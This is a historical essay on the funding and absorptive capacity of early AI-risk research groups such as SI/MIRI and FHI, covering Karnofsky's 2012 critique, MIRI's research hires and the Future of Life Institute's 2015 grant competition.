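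One of Karnofsky's complaints was that SI argued badly. Raising awareness of AI risk was one of its main goals, yet he had never seen it clearly answer any of his three objections. Muehlhauser partly agreed, but replied that there were far too many objections to answer, because each critic thought a different solution was obvious. Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AIs, for example, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity. Answering them all would take time, money and capable writers who would accept a nonprofit salary and a slower career. With help from Beckstead, Shulman and Paul Christiano, Muehlhauser had outlined a paper that would make the case for AI risk in general terms, but they had lacked the resources to write it.

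A donor could have helped get that paper written. It had an outline and four people who understood the argument, which is more than most of the projects on Muehlhauser's price list had. Writing it would have taken one or two people a few months but, as with the primers, the few people who could do it were already busy.

Karnofsky also thought an organization making such important claims should have more impressive supporters. People had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but after watching both speak at the Summit, he suspected they disagreed with SI. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety depended on openness and strong institutions. If he was right about Thiel, who was SI's largest donor, then Thiel was not giving mainly to support Friendly AI research, and growth in SI's income would not have shown that informed people valued that research.

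Muehlhauser accepted that SI lacked such endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had never tried very hard to get them. He pointed to the pages on AI risk in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which discussed Yudkowsky and Omohundro and ignored the much larger field of machine ethics. SI also had some support among AGI developers. Moshe Looks of Google had told the audience at FHI's Winter Intelligence conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right, a remark Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed in their 2011 conversation. SI could have asked people like Looks for a public statement with almost no effort. Such statements would have made it easier to recruit academics, who had reason to worry about how an association with SI would affect their reputations.

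SI's reputation was an obstacle. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a LessWrong post, criticized how SI presented itself to outsiders. In a discussion on the site, a critic of SI reported that most people they had met elsewhere who knew of SI thought it was full of crazy people. The critic said that many who held this view were clever and some had doctorates from leading universities. But in 2014 the post's writer added a note that it had rested on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of SI. Karnofsky relied on much the same kind of public material, but his account of SI's management is more reliable than the post because SI's director confirmed much of it.

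Karnofsky's next complaint was about feedback. SI had begun to publish monthly updates and a strategic plan, but he found no clear measures by which it could fail. Its goals were very basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers. He wanted it to attempt something that outsiders would recognize as difficult, preferably a product it could sell. Tallinn had already told him that this was like requiring the cure for a fatal disease to have some other use. Muehlhauser thought that most products would be a large distraction, and that nobody can get quick feedback on forecasts about the next 30 years. But he admitted that FHI worked on the same kind of question and had more to show for it, including many peer-reviewed papers and awards for Bostrom.

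Feedback matters more for a large grant than for a small one. A donor who gives $20,000 for a paper can see whether the paper comes out, as SI's own grant to Briggs shows, but a donor who triples SI's budget has to know whether the money is still achieving anything in the second and third years. SI had no way of telling them. Developing commercial products would have been a poor solution because it would have taken up the time of the researchers whose work the donor wanted. Asking a few outside academics to review SI's research once a year would have taken much less of that time.

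Karnofsky's complaint most relevant to hiring takes up only a line of the post. He thought that SI's staff believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people, and that this made SI too inclined to hire people who already shared its views. If so, SI caused some of its own talent shortage, and a donor could not have fixed that part by funding more positions. Muehlhauser conceded that people at SI, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality, but he did not respond to the point about hiring. His requirement that members of a Friendly AI team be deeply committed to reducing AI risk suggests that Karnofsky was at least partly right, although SI's wish to keep some of its research secret was an argument for being selective.

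Karnofsky then asked why an institute for Friendly AI spent so little time working on Friendly AI. Its staff seemed to put more work into LessWrong, rationality training and popular books, and it published little for its size. Muehlhauser answered that until very recently SI had neither the money nor the community to start a research team. He said a team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a community concerned about AI risk that was large enough to include some exceptional mathematicians. In his view, SI could get both only by first building a movement through the Summit, LessWrong and Yudkowsky's fiction.

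On this account, SI could not pay for a research team at all below a certain level of funding, so the returns to funding did not simply diminish. Another $1 million a year would have brought SI's 2010 budget to about $1.6 million, little more than half the cost of the team alone if "a few million" means three. By Muehlhauser's reasoning, SI would have spent a grant of that size mostly on outreach, and the donor would have had to believe that outreach was worth $1 million a year.

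The threshold is questionable. FHI was hiring technical researchers one at a time, and SI could presumably have paid two mathematicians before it could afford ten. Muehlhauser may have been thinking of a team that would eventually build an AGI, which would need to be much larger than a group writing papers. Karnofsky had a different objection. If SI's real work was making people more rational so that they would support its mission, he wanted evidence that its own staff were unusually rational, and he had seen none.

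Karnofsky also counted the 2009 theft against SI, as a failure of hiring or financial controls, and complained that SI had never explained it properly in public. Muehlhauser replied that at least three staff members and an outside treasurer now checked the accounts regularly. This was the easiest problem to fix, and SI had largely fixed it before Karnofsky's post appeared.

### Withholding money

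Karnofsky declined to recommend SI and also thought that "at this point, given SI's current financial state", donors would probably help its mission more by withholding money than by giving it. But he found the case for giving SI some funding stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

These claims are about the value of additional funding. They imply that SI's first few hundred thousand dollars might have been worth spending, but that SI was already past the point where more money did any good. Karnofsky's view therefore puts SI's absorptive capacity below about $1 million a year. It also implies that a large grant would have been a mistake in 2012 and a worse mistake in 2010, before the reforms.

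Karnofsky's claim that donations to SI would do harm is much stronger than GiveWell's refusal to recommend it. GiveWell was looking for outstanding opportunities, and Karnofsky compared SI with every charity that asks for donations. A group can fail that test and still do work worth more than it costs. Muehlhauser thought it was enough to compare SI with other groups working on AI risk, because he believed the risk mattered more than anything else a donor could address, a premise Karnofsky rejected. The non-recommendation alone is therefore weak evidence about absorptive capacity, and a reader has to look at why Karnofsky expected donations to do harm.

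He gave two reasons. One was his theory that SI's approach made AI more dangerous, which matters only to someone who accepts it. The other was that if donors held back, SI would have to improve, or its supporters would have money for something better. Muehlhauser replied that improving an organization also costs money, and that donors do not find it exciting. He also thought reforming SI would be easier than starting a new group, because SI already had donors, staff, attention and experience of a very awkward mission. He granted that a new group could start without SI's bad reputation. If someone founded a better organization that was just as flexible, he wrote, SI should probably close and try to bring its donors and best people to it.

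The incentive argument was not properly tested. Muehlhauser's reforms began in autumn 2011, months before Karnofsky told donors to hold back, so the advice cannot have caused them. Donations to SI fell in 2011, which shows that it could reform without an increase in donations, though its total spending was rising. Donors then gave more in 2012 despite Karnofsky's advice. The post may still have pushed SI to explain itself, since the price list and the long replies followed within months.

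Karnofsky proposed a donor-advised fund for donors who wanted to keep supporting the cause. Donors to such a fund set money aside in an account at a charity and recommend grants from it later. One person could open the account on behalf of several donors and put "existential risk" in its name, so that anyone thinking of starting a new organization would know the money was there. Muehlhauser objected that the charity would not be legally bound to follow the donors' wishes. Karnofsky said Vanguard, Schwab and Fidelity would be unlikely to overrule them, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it.

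The fund would also have suited Muehlhauser's account of SI's needs. If a research team cost $3 million a year and a smaller one was no use, a donor with $1 million a year could have saved for six years and then paid for a team for two. SI or a rival could have applied for the money once it had candidates and a plan. But a fund does not train anybody or build a community while it grows. If Muehlhauser was right that years of outreach had to come before the research, and every donor had saved instead, the number of available mathematicians would not have increased.

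Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer whose comment on the dangers of flawed safety proofs Karnofsky had quoted, asked for an example of an organization impressive enough to take on AI risk in general. Wei Dai also asked how likely such a group was to appear within five or ten years if many of SI's donors switched to a fund. Muehlhauser said he would like to hear the answer too. The case for saving depends heavily on the answer. Tallinn could name only two to five safety-minded research groups in the world in 2011, depending on how he counted, so a fund would have had to attract new recipients to be much use.

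Karnofsky considered reducing existential risk a promising cause throughout, and he had put it on GiveWell Labs' agenda. He argued that donors should not support an organization just because they care about its cause and nobody else is working on it. His verdict applied to SI with the size and management it had at the time.

### Whether money or management had held SI back

Muehlhauser first responded to the post by listing what had changed since September 2011. Before then, he wrote, SI had hardly supervised its staff, had tracked the costs of almost none of its projects, and had ignored its accountant's recommendations. He expected SI to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He claimed only that SI was reaching a basic level of competence, not that it had become excellent.

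Yudkowsky added that SI had been improving since Willey joined in 2009. She had started monthly financial reports and helped cancel some programs that achieved little for their cost. He wrote that these improvements required more money than SI had in earlier years, and could not have happened if donors had waited for them before giving.

Muehlhauser publicly disagreed with him, writing in a comment under Karnofsky's post that "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things" and blaming a gap in general rationality. He said that the donor database, strategic plan, staff work logs and closer monitoring of the bank accounts had cost very little. Better bookkeeping, a new website and project management had cost more, but still less than some things SI had previously paid for, such as Goertzel's AGI research and apartments in Berkeley for visiting fellows. He said that all of it was in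 *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He had never managed anything before, he wrote, so when he had a problem he read what experts advised, asked people who had already solved it, and did what they said. Most of SI's advisors told him that nobody from SI had ever asked them for advice.

Yudkowsky then explained that he had not meant to blame SI's difficulties on a lack of funds. He said he had known that he could not run the organization, and the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept SI open until it found Muehlhauser, and had let it take risks such as paying him to stay on well before anybody knew he would become director. After they talked, Muehlhauser decided that several things he had considered avoidable mistakes by Yudkowsky were less foreseeable than he had thought, or were not mistakes.

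Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky could both be right. SI needed enough money to stay open and pay a promising intern, which it had. It then needed someone who would do ordinary administrative work, and for years more money did not get it such a person. Each man had a reason to tell the story as he did, since Muehlhauser had fixed the problems and Yudkowsky had been at SI throughout. But Muehlhauser's examples are specific, and most describe things any small office can do on any budget.

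Yudkowsky's argument supports the funding SI already had. It would support a much larger budget only if a lack of money had been limiting the search for a manager, and there is little sign of that. Willey and Muehlhauser both arrived as interns. One person who had offered to help run SI recalled being told that they were "too competent" and should do something more useful, such as start another business. The same person wrote that SI's scoring system for visiting fellows gave points for conference papers and popularity on LessWrong, but none for administrative work or improving the organization. Another insider, however, remembered the fellows program as partly a way to find new managers. If so, SI was looking for managers among people it had mostly chosen for other abilities.

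A donor could have paid for a proper search for a manager. Suppose SI had tried out ten candidates for six months each, at Willey's salary of about $50,000 a year, and each had a one-in-ten chance of doing as well as Muehlhauser. The trials would have cost $250,000, a quarter of a $1 million grant, and the chance of finding at least one good manager would have been about 65 percent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and somebody would have had to supervise the candidates.

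If Muehlhauser's account is right, SI's leaders would not have spent a $1 million grant in 2010 on better management, because that was already cheap and they had not done it. They would probably have spent it on more visiting fellows, more rationality training and perhaps Vassar's panel on diet. Muehlhauser recalled that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate to SI, because he could see it from the inside, and that he was not the only one there who felt this way. If Yudkowsky's account is right, the grant would have had some value because it would have made SI safer from collapse and allowed more experiments with staff, though SI survived without it.

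By May 2012 Muehlhauser was comfortable asking for donations and said that SI now needed more money. By his account, SI's capacity had changed within about a year, mostly through work that cost little. A donor in 2010 might therefore have done best to offer a large grant on condition that SI first appoint a competent manager. It is hard to say how quickly SI could have met that condition. One commenter, who had seen the Wikimedia Foundation and two other nonprofits go through the same change, thought it commonly took years and always looked obvious afterwards.

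### What the evaluation says about FHI and academics

Karnofsky did not assess FHI. He also did not suggest it to donors as an alternative to SI, but this means little because he was answering readers who had asked about SI.

Most of his complaints about SI as an organization do not apply to FHI, which published far more in academic journals and had Oxford's hiring rules and administration. Muehlhauser himself called FHI highly productive for its size. He reported in 2012 that it had concentrated its research on AI risk for the previous nine months and would continue for at least another year. He thought SI was better placed to do unconventional things, such as the wiki or research that academics would find strange. Bostrom also saw the two as complementary, and said that if one of them were about to close, that would probably be the one to support.

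Karnofsky's objections to the theory also applied to work outside SI. He criticized a paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on AI systems that only answer questions, because it seemed to assume that such a system would be an agent locked in a box. He made the same complaint about Omohundro's work on AI drives, which defines an AI as something with goals. A donor convinced by his argument about tools would have had to expect less from some of FHI's research and from one of the most promising researchers outside FHI.

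But that donor would also have had a new topic to fund. Karnofsky had found almost nothing in print on whether an AGI could work as a tool, and the question was narrow enough for an academic with no connection to SI to study. At the price SI offered Briggs, a paper on it would have cost $20,000. Karnofsky's preference for testing systems step by step also fits the research on verifying complex software that the AAAI panel had recommended in 2009. Universities could have taken money for that work without involving SI, though with the usual risk that researchers would relabel existing projects.

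## What happened when more money arrived

The years from 2013 to 2017 are the closest thing to a test of how much money the field could use, since GiveWell never gave SI a trial grant. FHI and university researchers received far more money for work on AI risk in those years than they had around 2010. SI, which renamed itself MIRI in 2013, mostly changed how it spent the money it had. The test is imperfect because AI also improved quickly during this period and many more people began to take its risks seriously.

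### MIRI after the Singularity Summit

MIRI had sold the Summit and left rationality training to CFAR, so from 2013 it could concentrate on mathematics. It held workshops for outside mathematicians, partly to build a community of people who could do its research. A workshop in November 2012 led to a result that Paul Christiano presented at Harvard and was still developing a year later. A classic theorem shows that a formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Christiano's work suggested that a reasoning system can avoid this limit if it does not demand infinite precision.

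In the table below, the 2012 and 2013 spending figures come from tax returns, and the 2015 budget is Open Philanthropy's estimate. The hires are those MIRI (2016) listed in an online Q&A with its staff that October.

| Year | Spending | Researchers hired | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1,314,099 | – | November workshop |
| 2013 | $702,093 | – | A paper on AI systems that build their own successors |
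| 2014 | – | Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares | First written technical agenda |
| 2015 | About $1 million | Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch, Scott Garrabrant | Work on the 2014 agenda |
| 2016 | – | Abram Demski and Mihály Bárász had agreed to join | "Logical Induction" and a second agenda, on machine learning |

MIRI's budget in 2015 was about a quarter smaller than SI's spending in 2012, but it had about seven researchers, including Yudkowsky. In 2012, the people Muehlhauser could name at SI were doing research on AI risk equivalent to only 1.55 full-time posts. MIRI therefore funded most of this growth with money that SI had previously spent on other things. A donor in 2010 could have pressed for the same change without paying for a larger institute.

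But Muehlhauser also explained that MIRI could now drop its other work because CFAR, FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, had taken over rationality training, strategy research and community-building. Somebody still had to pay for that work, so the field's costs did not fall as much as MIRI's.

### What MIRI thought it lacked in 2013

On October 27, 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford. MIRI (2014) published a summary that all five had approved. They talked much more about people and problems than about money. Karnofsky observed that both sides thought Friendly AI needed more "person-power" but disagreed about where to find it.

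Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve a problem 50 or 80 percent of the way before it could hand the rest to academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in ordinary English would be enough, because academics are trained to turn vague problems into precise ones. A donor could have funded academics straight away if Steinhardt and Amodei were right, but would have had to wait for the few people at MIRI who could prepare the problems if Yudkowsky was.

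MIRI had one problem ready, which it called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI rewrites itself only when it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also rely on proofs, so the AI has to trust that whatever the new version proves is true. But a sufficiently strong proof system cannot prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could prove that any action is safe. In the full transcript, which MIRI (2014) also published, Yudkowsky says this might turn out not to be an obstacle to real AI. He valued the problem because other people could work on it, and it was extremely difficult to find others they could. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it was not a big obstacle, but had still assumed that MIRI expected to have to overcome it.

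Karnofsky thought the whole problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky trained and needed an academic field the size of string theory. He wanted MIRI to spend more time with people who worked on AI. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Muehlhauser said engaging academics was already a large part of his work, but he worried about doing all the research in public.

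Muehlhauser also said that very few people had decided to think about the problem full-time, so MIRI had almost nobody to argue with. Yudkowsky wanted to see evidence of skill before he believed someone had it. He said Fallenstein, who had been working on the problems for many weeks, might be acquiring that skill, and MIRI hired Fallenstein the following year. A donor could have paid for more people to work on the problems for that long, but Yudkowsky and a few colleagues would still have had to judge the results.

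### The reviews of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had its own advisors and outside academics review MIRI's research, and then gave MIRI $500,000. According to MIRI, the reviewers were unimpressed by preliminary results that led to its paper "Logical Induction". Open Philanthropy's advisors also doubted that three of MIRI's main topics were likely to matter for safety: decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to reason about mathematical statements one has not proved) and Vingean reflection (how to reason about agents smarter than oneself). But one outside reviewer praised a result in which a formal logic reasons about a version of itself, calling it "an important milestone". MIRI had no reason to invent the unfavorable verdicts, so its account of them is credible.

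Soares, who had taken over from Muehlhauser as executive director, saw the same work very differently. In 2015 he named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Garrabrant joined that year and soon developed logical induction, which Soares considered serious progress on two or three of the five. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also thought the paper was important.

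By 2015, MIRI could hire a researcher and get the kind of result it wanted within about a year. Whether that was a good use of the money depends on the value of the result, which Soares and Open Philanthropy's advisors disagreed about. A donor who shared the advisors' doubts would have judged MIRI's absorptive capacity to be quite low, even though its hiring was going well.

In October 2016 MIRI planned to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers, and thought its administrative staff could support them with little expansion. Management had been one of its main weaknesses four years earlier. But good writers were still scarce. MIRI gave priority to candidates who could write well and quickly, and Soares thought MIRI had spent too much of the year writing up results.

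### FHI's growth and the money it could not spend

FHI's most influential work from these years was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and wrote papers on questions that came up. Sandberg reports that FHI's funding increased substantially after the book's success. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* also links FHI's growth to the book, which Elon Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed.

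James Martin's early grants thus helped FHI raise money later. This is the field's best example of funding that built capacity, but *Superintelligence* took one person about five years to write. More unrestricted money in 2010 might have saved Bostrom some fundraising and administration. It could hardly have paid for a second such book, because the field had no one else like him to write it.

FHI used the new money to start several programs. It set up an AI safety initiative named after the donor Alexander Tamas and, in 2016, a center for AI strategy. It was also involved in the new Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million to study decisions under deep uncertainty. Its AI governance program began in 2017 and became FHI's largest team. FHI grew from about 12 staff in April 2014 to around 40 at its peak just before the pandemic,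 an increase of roughly five people a year.

Sandberg recalls that FHI's job advertisements attracted great interest, but that candidates often seemed too narrow and not inclined enough to connect their research with other people's. In 2018 FHI therefore began a program that paid promising young researchers to spend two years there. By then it had enough senior staff to teach them, unlike in 2010, when it had only Bostrom and three other researchers.

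Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. A large part of the second grant was never spent, even though there were people who wanted jobs at FHI. Sandberg blames the Faculty of Philosophy, which had little administrative capacity for hiring and froze it in 2020. He was on FHI's side in a long dispute with the faculty, but the unspent money supports his account. If a donor had offered FHI several million dollars in 2010, the institute might have run into the same problem much sooner, since the sum would have been far larger relative to its size.

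### The grant competition of 2015

The largest test of capacity outside the two institutes came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark helped found. In January 2015 FLI held a three-day conference on AI in Puerto Rico for 79 people. It then published an open letter in favor of research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", which many leading AI researchers signed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported that on January 15 Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants (CSER 2015).

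The Future of Life Institute (FLI) offered most of the money as grants of $100,000 to $500,000 for projects of up to three years, according to its *Request for proposals*. Short first proposals were due March 1. Tegmark (2015), in *AI grant results*, reported about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and FLI invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) puts the amount requested at $105 million.

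The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 awards on July 1. Its annual report gives their total as $7.1 million, but the awards listed in that report add up to $6,704,830. *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page on FLI's website, gives $6.5 million. The calculations here use the list. The smallest award was $20,000, the median was $125,000, and the largest was $1.5 million for a research center under Bostrom.

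| Recipients | Awards | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's center | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Others already in or close to the field | 9 | $1,015,999 | 15% |
| Everyone else | 27 | $4,188,831 | 62% |

The nine are Fallenstein, Christiano, Sotala, Salamon, Steinhardt, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Katja Grace and Seth Baum. This classification is a judgment call, and one could also include Wendell Wallach, who received $180,000 for workshops. Bostrom, Evans and Cotton-Barratt together received $1,846,882, which matches Sandberg's figure of $1.8 million for FHI's researchers.

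Most of the money went to newcomers. Stuart Russell received $342,727 for work on how AI systems could learn human values, and Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 for work on predicting when AI systems will fail. None of the nine outsiders who around 2010 had seemed most likely to receive grants, such as Omohundro and Yampolskiy, led a winning project. They may not have applied, but their absence suggests that a list of people who had already written about the risk is a poor guide to who would take money to study it.

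### Where the good proposals ran out

The $105 million that researchers asked for is a very poor measure of capacity, because a short first proposal took little work. The last few grants are a better guide to it. Musk's donation could cover only $6 million of awards in this round. Open Philanthropy thought good proposals would miss out, and added $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund everything the review panel had rated among the strongest. If most projects ran for three years, the winners absorbed a little over $2 million a year.

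About eight of the 37 projects would have fallen below the cut-off without the extra money, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This evidence is thin because it comes from the recipients' own progress reports, but it doesn't suggest that the last million dollars was wasted.

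The academics might have used more money under better rules. FLI advised finalists that proposals for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which made applying less worthwhile. Some applicants from leading institutions withdrew strong proposals between the rounds, perhaps partly for this reason. But Open Philanthropy found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from FLI's figures. It also thought some of the winners would have found money elsewhere.

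The donor's terms also made the money harder to spend. FLI had to spend Musk's money in equal parts over three years, so funding one-year projects would leave some of it unspent. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy helped redesign about ten budgets to fit these terms. He later thought the results were worth Open Philanthropy's money, but was less sure they were worth his time.

### What the grants produced

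By April 2017 FLI had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants, or about $156,000 of awards per paper, with much of the research still to be done. This was fairly close to the price LessWrong users had discussed in 2011, when they considered buying 100 good papers on AI safety for $100,000 each. The count does not show how many of the 43 papers would have helped to control an advanced AI.

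Open Philanthropy tried to judge this, with low confidence and without studying the projects in depth. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. These 13 were about a third of the awards. Eight other grants went to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They would probably have done something similar anyway.

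Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some academics were simply continuing their existing work under a new description. This concern is more convincing because Open Philanthropy had helped to fund the competition and choose the winners, so it had some reason to think well of them. It was also surprised by how little many projects cost. A number of them had around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Grants that small could hardly have paid for a new research group, so they probably paid for some of the time of people who also had other work.

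Such sums went further at a very small organization. AI Impacts, Grace's project on forecasting AI, received $49,310 from FLI and $8,700 from FHI. Together these could pay a part-time researcher until September 2016. The project then announced that it no longer urgently needed money.

### Hidden capacity or changed conditions

The competition can be taken as evidence that many people at universities would have worked on AI risk earlier if funding had been available. Open Philanthropy believed that nobody had explicitly offered grants for mainstream academic work on the subject before. When FLI did, about 300 applications arrived within 45 days of Musk's announcement. Open Philanthropy had followed the field for years, yet its *Future of Life Institute general support* describes the number of strong proposals as unexpectedly high.

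The topics also support this view, because researchers could have written many of the winning proposals five years earlier. Of the 32 research projects, only Fuxin Li's, on when a deep network will be wrong, mentions deep networks in its title. Open Philanthropy noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. Other projects dealt with software verification, machine ethics or legal liability, which academics were already studying in 2010.

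But they might not have wanted to. About 85 people discussed machine intelligence at FHI's Winter Intelligence conference in January 2011, slightly more than attended FLI's conference in Puerto Rico. No open letter or $10 million donation followed. In the four years between the two meetings, neural networks began to recognize images well, *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI in public. More than 8,600 people signed FLI's letter, so an academic who applied for a grant in 2015 no longer risked looking like a crank.

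Tom Dietterich and Bart Selman, who served on the AAAI panel that saw no urgency in 2009, later won FLI grants of $200,000 and $24,950 respectively. Selman attributed the change in researchers' opinions mainly to progress in AI. This suggests that conditions had changed, rather than that researchers had been ready to do the work in 2009 and lacked only funding. But nobody had offered either man such a grant in 2009, so it is unclear from their behavior how much the money mattered.

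FLI's call also covered much more than catastrophic risk. For example, FLI paid $399,210 for work on autonomous weapons, legal liability and the economic effects of AI. FHI's 2012 call for papers on AGI drew 39 submissions. The gap between 39 and 300 partly reflects FLI's wider choice of subjects, as well as the money and the changed mood.

The number of applicants in 2015 is therefore weak evidence of how many a donor would have found in 2010. Some of the insiders who won grants were also not yet available in 2010. Steinhardt, for example, was still a graduate student in 2013. But universities would have handled the money in much the same way. A professor could have put a student on a new project, and $125,000 would have bought a similar amount of work. The danger of relabeled projects would have been at least as great, because fewer academics believed in the risk.

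A smaller competition would have been a fairly cheap experiment in 2010. Judging by its figures, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent about $145,000 on conferences in 2015, mainly the one in Puerto Rico, and volunteers did most of its administration. The organizers would have needed AI experts to judge the proposals (FLI had 16 reviewers), and a badly run competition could have discouraged good applicants from working on the subject. But if few good proposals had arrived, the donor could have kept most of the money.

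## How funders explained their decisions

As far as Open Philanthropy knew, nobody had run a competition like this before 2015. Donors may have held back because they realized the field couldn't use the money, because they thought the cause unimportant, or because they distrusted the people asking. Someone who thought the danger was remote in 2010 had no reason to find out how many researchers a grant could hire, and someone who distrusted SI might have funded similar work at a university. A refusal to give is therefore evidence about absorptive capacity only if the donor had considered what more money would buy.

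### Thiel and Tallinn

Thiel said that a small sum had large leverage at SI, which is a claim about the first few hundred thousand dollars. His $250,000 was a large share of SI's yearly donations, so it clearly made a difference, but this doesn't show what $1 million would have done. He could easily have afforded $1 million a year. He may have given less because he thought SI couldn't use more, or because SI never asked for more, and his remark fits either explanation.

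Fear may not have been Thiel's main motive. Two decades afterwards, he recalled that around 2003 people still told a mostly hopeful story about AI, in which it was dangerous but hard work could make it friendly. But this recollection describes the mood of the time more than his reasons for giving.

SI's staff told Karnofsky in February 2011 that Jaan Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to SI's ideas, found none, and became a donor. This is SI's account, given to an evaluator who had just complained that few impressive people endorsed SI. The search was also short and limited to one region. In 2009, the AAAI panel had published a report expressing skepticism about an intelligence explosion, although it gave little detailed argument for that view.

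In his own conversation with Karnofsky that May, Tallinn said SI's most important contribution by far was to point out the problem. SI was the first group to bring it to his attention, and the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of it. He admitted he knew little about SI's research, but he had programmed computers for most of his life and was willing to vouch for SI's staff as very intelligent and immersed in the problem. In follow-up emails with Karnofsky, Tallinn put the chance of AGI within two decades at 10 percent or more. He thought doing nothing would be much worse than starting to build safety tools too early.

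These are reasons to think the problem is important and the people are good. Just five months after he and Edwin Evans offered to match donations to SI, Tallinn remarked that it had enough money for its current work. Evidently a donor may support an institute without believing it is short of funds. Tallinn was also looking for something to do after Skype. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him at Effective Altruism Global (2018), remembered a Singularity Summit talk in which Tallinn described trying to work out what that should be.

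### What Karnofsky and Tallinn disagreed about

Karnofsky turned SI down, although he agreed in the February 2011 interview that an unfriendly AI could threaten humanity's existence and that a Friendly AI built first would be "astronomically beneficial." He doubted that SI had "the right team or the right approach." He also worried that the people who should have been better able to judge SI's arguments mostly ignored them.

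Some of SI's supporters had told Karnofsky that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation. He called this argument a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. He would not donate on that basis, and SI's staff said they didn't use the argument either. So both sides accepted that SI had to show a reasonable chance of achieving something.

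In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky already raised one of his 2012 objections, that specialized AI would make SI's theory useless. For example, an AI that could only do philosophy might quickly make SI's existing work obsolete. This objection would have applied to any institute doing the same work, however many good researchers a donor could find for it.

Tallinn replied that Karnofsky needed to be very sure of his position before dismissing SI. He broke part of that position into three claims: that the first AGI would be a tool that only reports its conclusions, that it would have no harmful side effects while working them out, and that nobody would use it to build a more dangerous kind of AGI. Tallinn read Karnofsky as putting the chance that all three were true above 99 percent. If the claims were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 99.7 percent. At 90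 percent each, the chance that at least one was false would be 27 percent, which is high enough to make SI's work worth considering.

Tallinn himself put the probability of the combination at less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent. Karnofsky answered that this wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough, and that he thought specialized AI was more likely to overtake SI's work before AGI arrived. Tallinn concluded that their disagreement about tools was enough to explain why they valued SI so differently. They did not disagree much about timing, as Karnofsky said that Tallinn's estimate of 10 percent within two decades didn't sound unreasonable.

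The two men wrote to each other for over a month but hardly mentioned salaries or hiring. Karnofsky had little reason to ask how many more researchers SI could employ, because he thought their work would probably be useless.

### Open Philanthropy's reasoning from 2014 to 2016

By 2014, GiveWell Labs had become the Open Philanthropy Project. It mainly advised Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who wanted to give away most of their fortune. It could now afford to fund a whole field if it found one it wanted to support.

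In June 2014, Alexander Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* ranked the threats that Open Philanthropy might work on. Berger put AI third, behind biosecurity and research on geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate, such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). He wasn't confident that AI should be even that high, because most academic AI researchers seemed not to worry about powerful autonomous systems and he was inclined to defer to them. But he had not seen "a rigorous public assessment by credible AI researchers" that supported their lack of concern, and he thought it might be worth paying for one.

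Berger guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two causes if Open Philanthropy took it up. Conversations about geoengineering had persuaded him that scientists wanted to do the research and that "funding is an obstacle." He made no such claim about AI, but Open Philanthropy had investigated AI less by then, so his silence is only weak evidence that AI researchers were less ready to use funding than climate scientists.

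Karnofsky added a note that he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did. He thought the stakes were large enough to justify work even with a fairly low chance of success. He wanted well-resourced, full-time efforts to think about how to prepare, with substantial help from mainstream computer scientists. His impression was that "efforts fitting this description do not exist currently." He was trying to find out whether they were missing because people had good reason to believe that no action was needed yet or because people were neglecting something useful, and he guessed that it was neglect.

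A funder who only supports existing organizations would have concluded from this that there was nothing to fund, while one willing to start an organization would have seen an opening. A group can't be well-resourced until someone gives it resources, so the absence of well-resourced groups in 2014 doesn't show that money could not have created one earlier. It does suggest that a donor in 2010 would have had to do much of the organizing.

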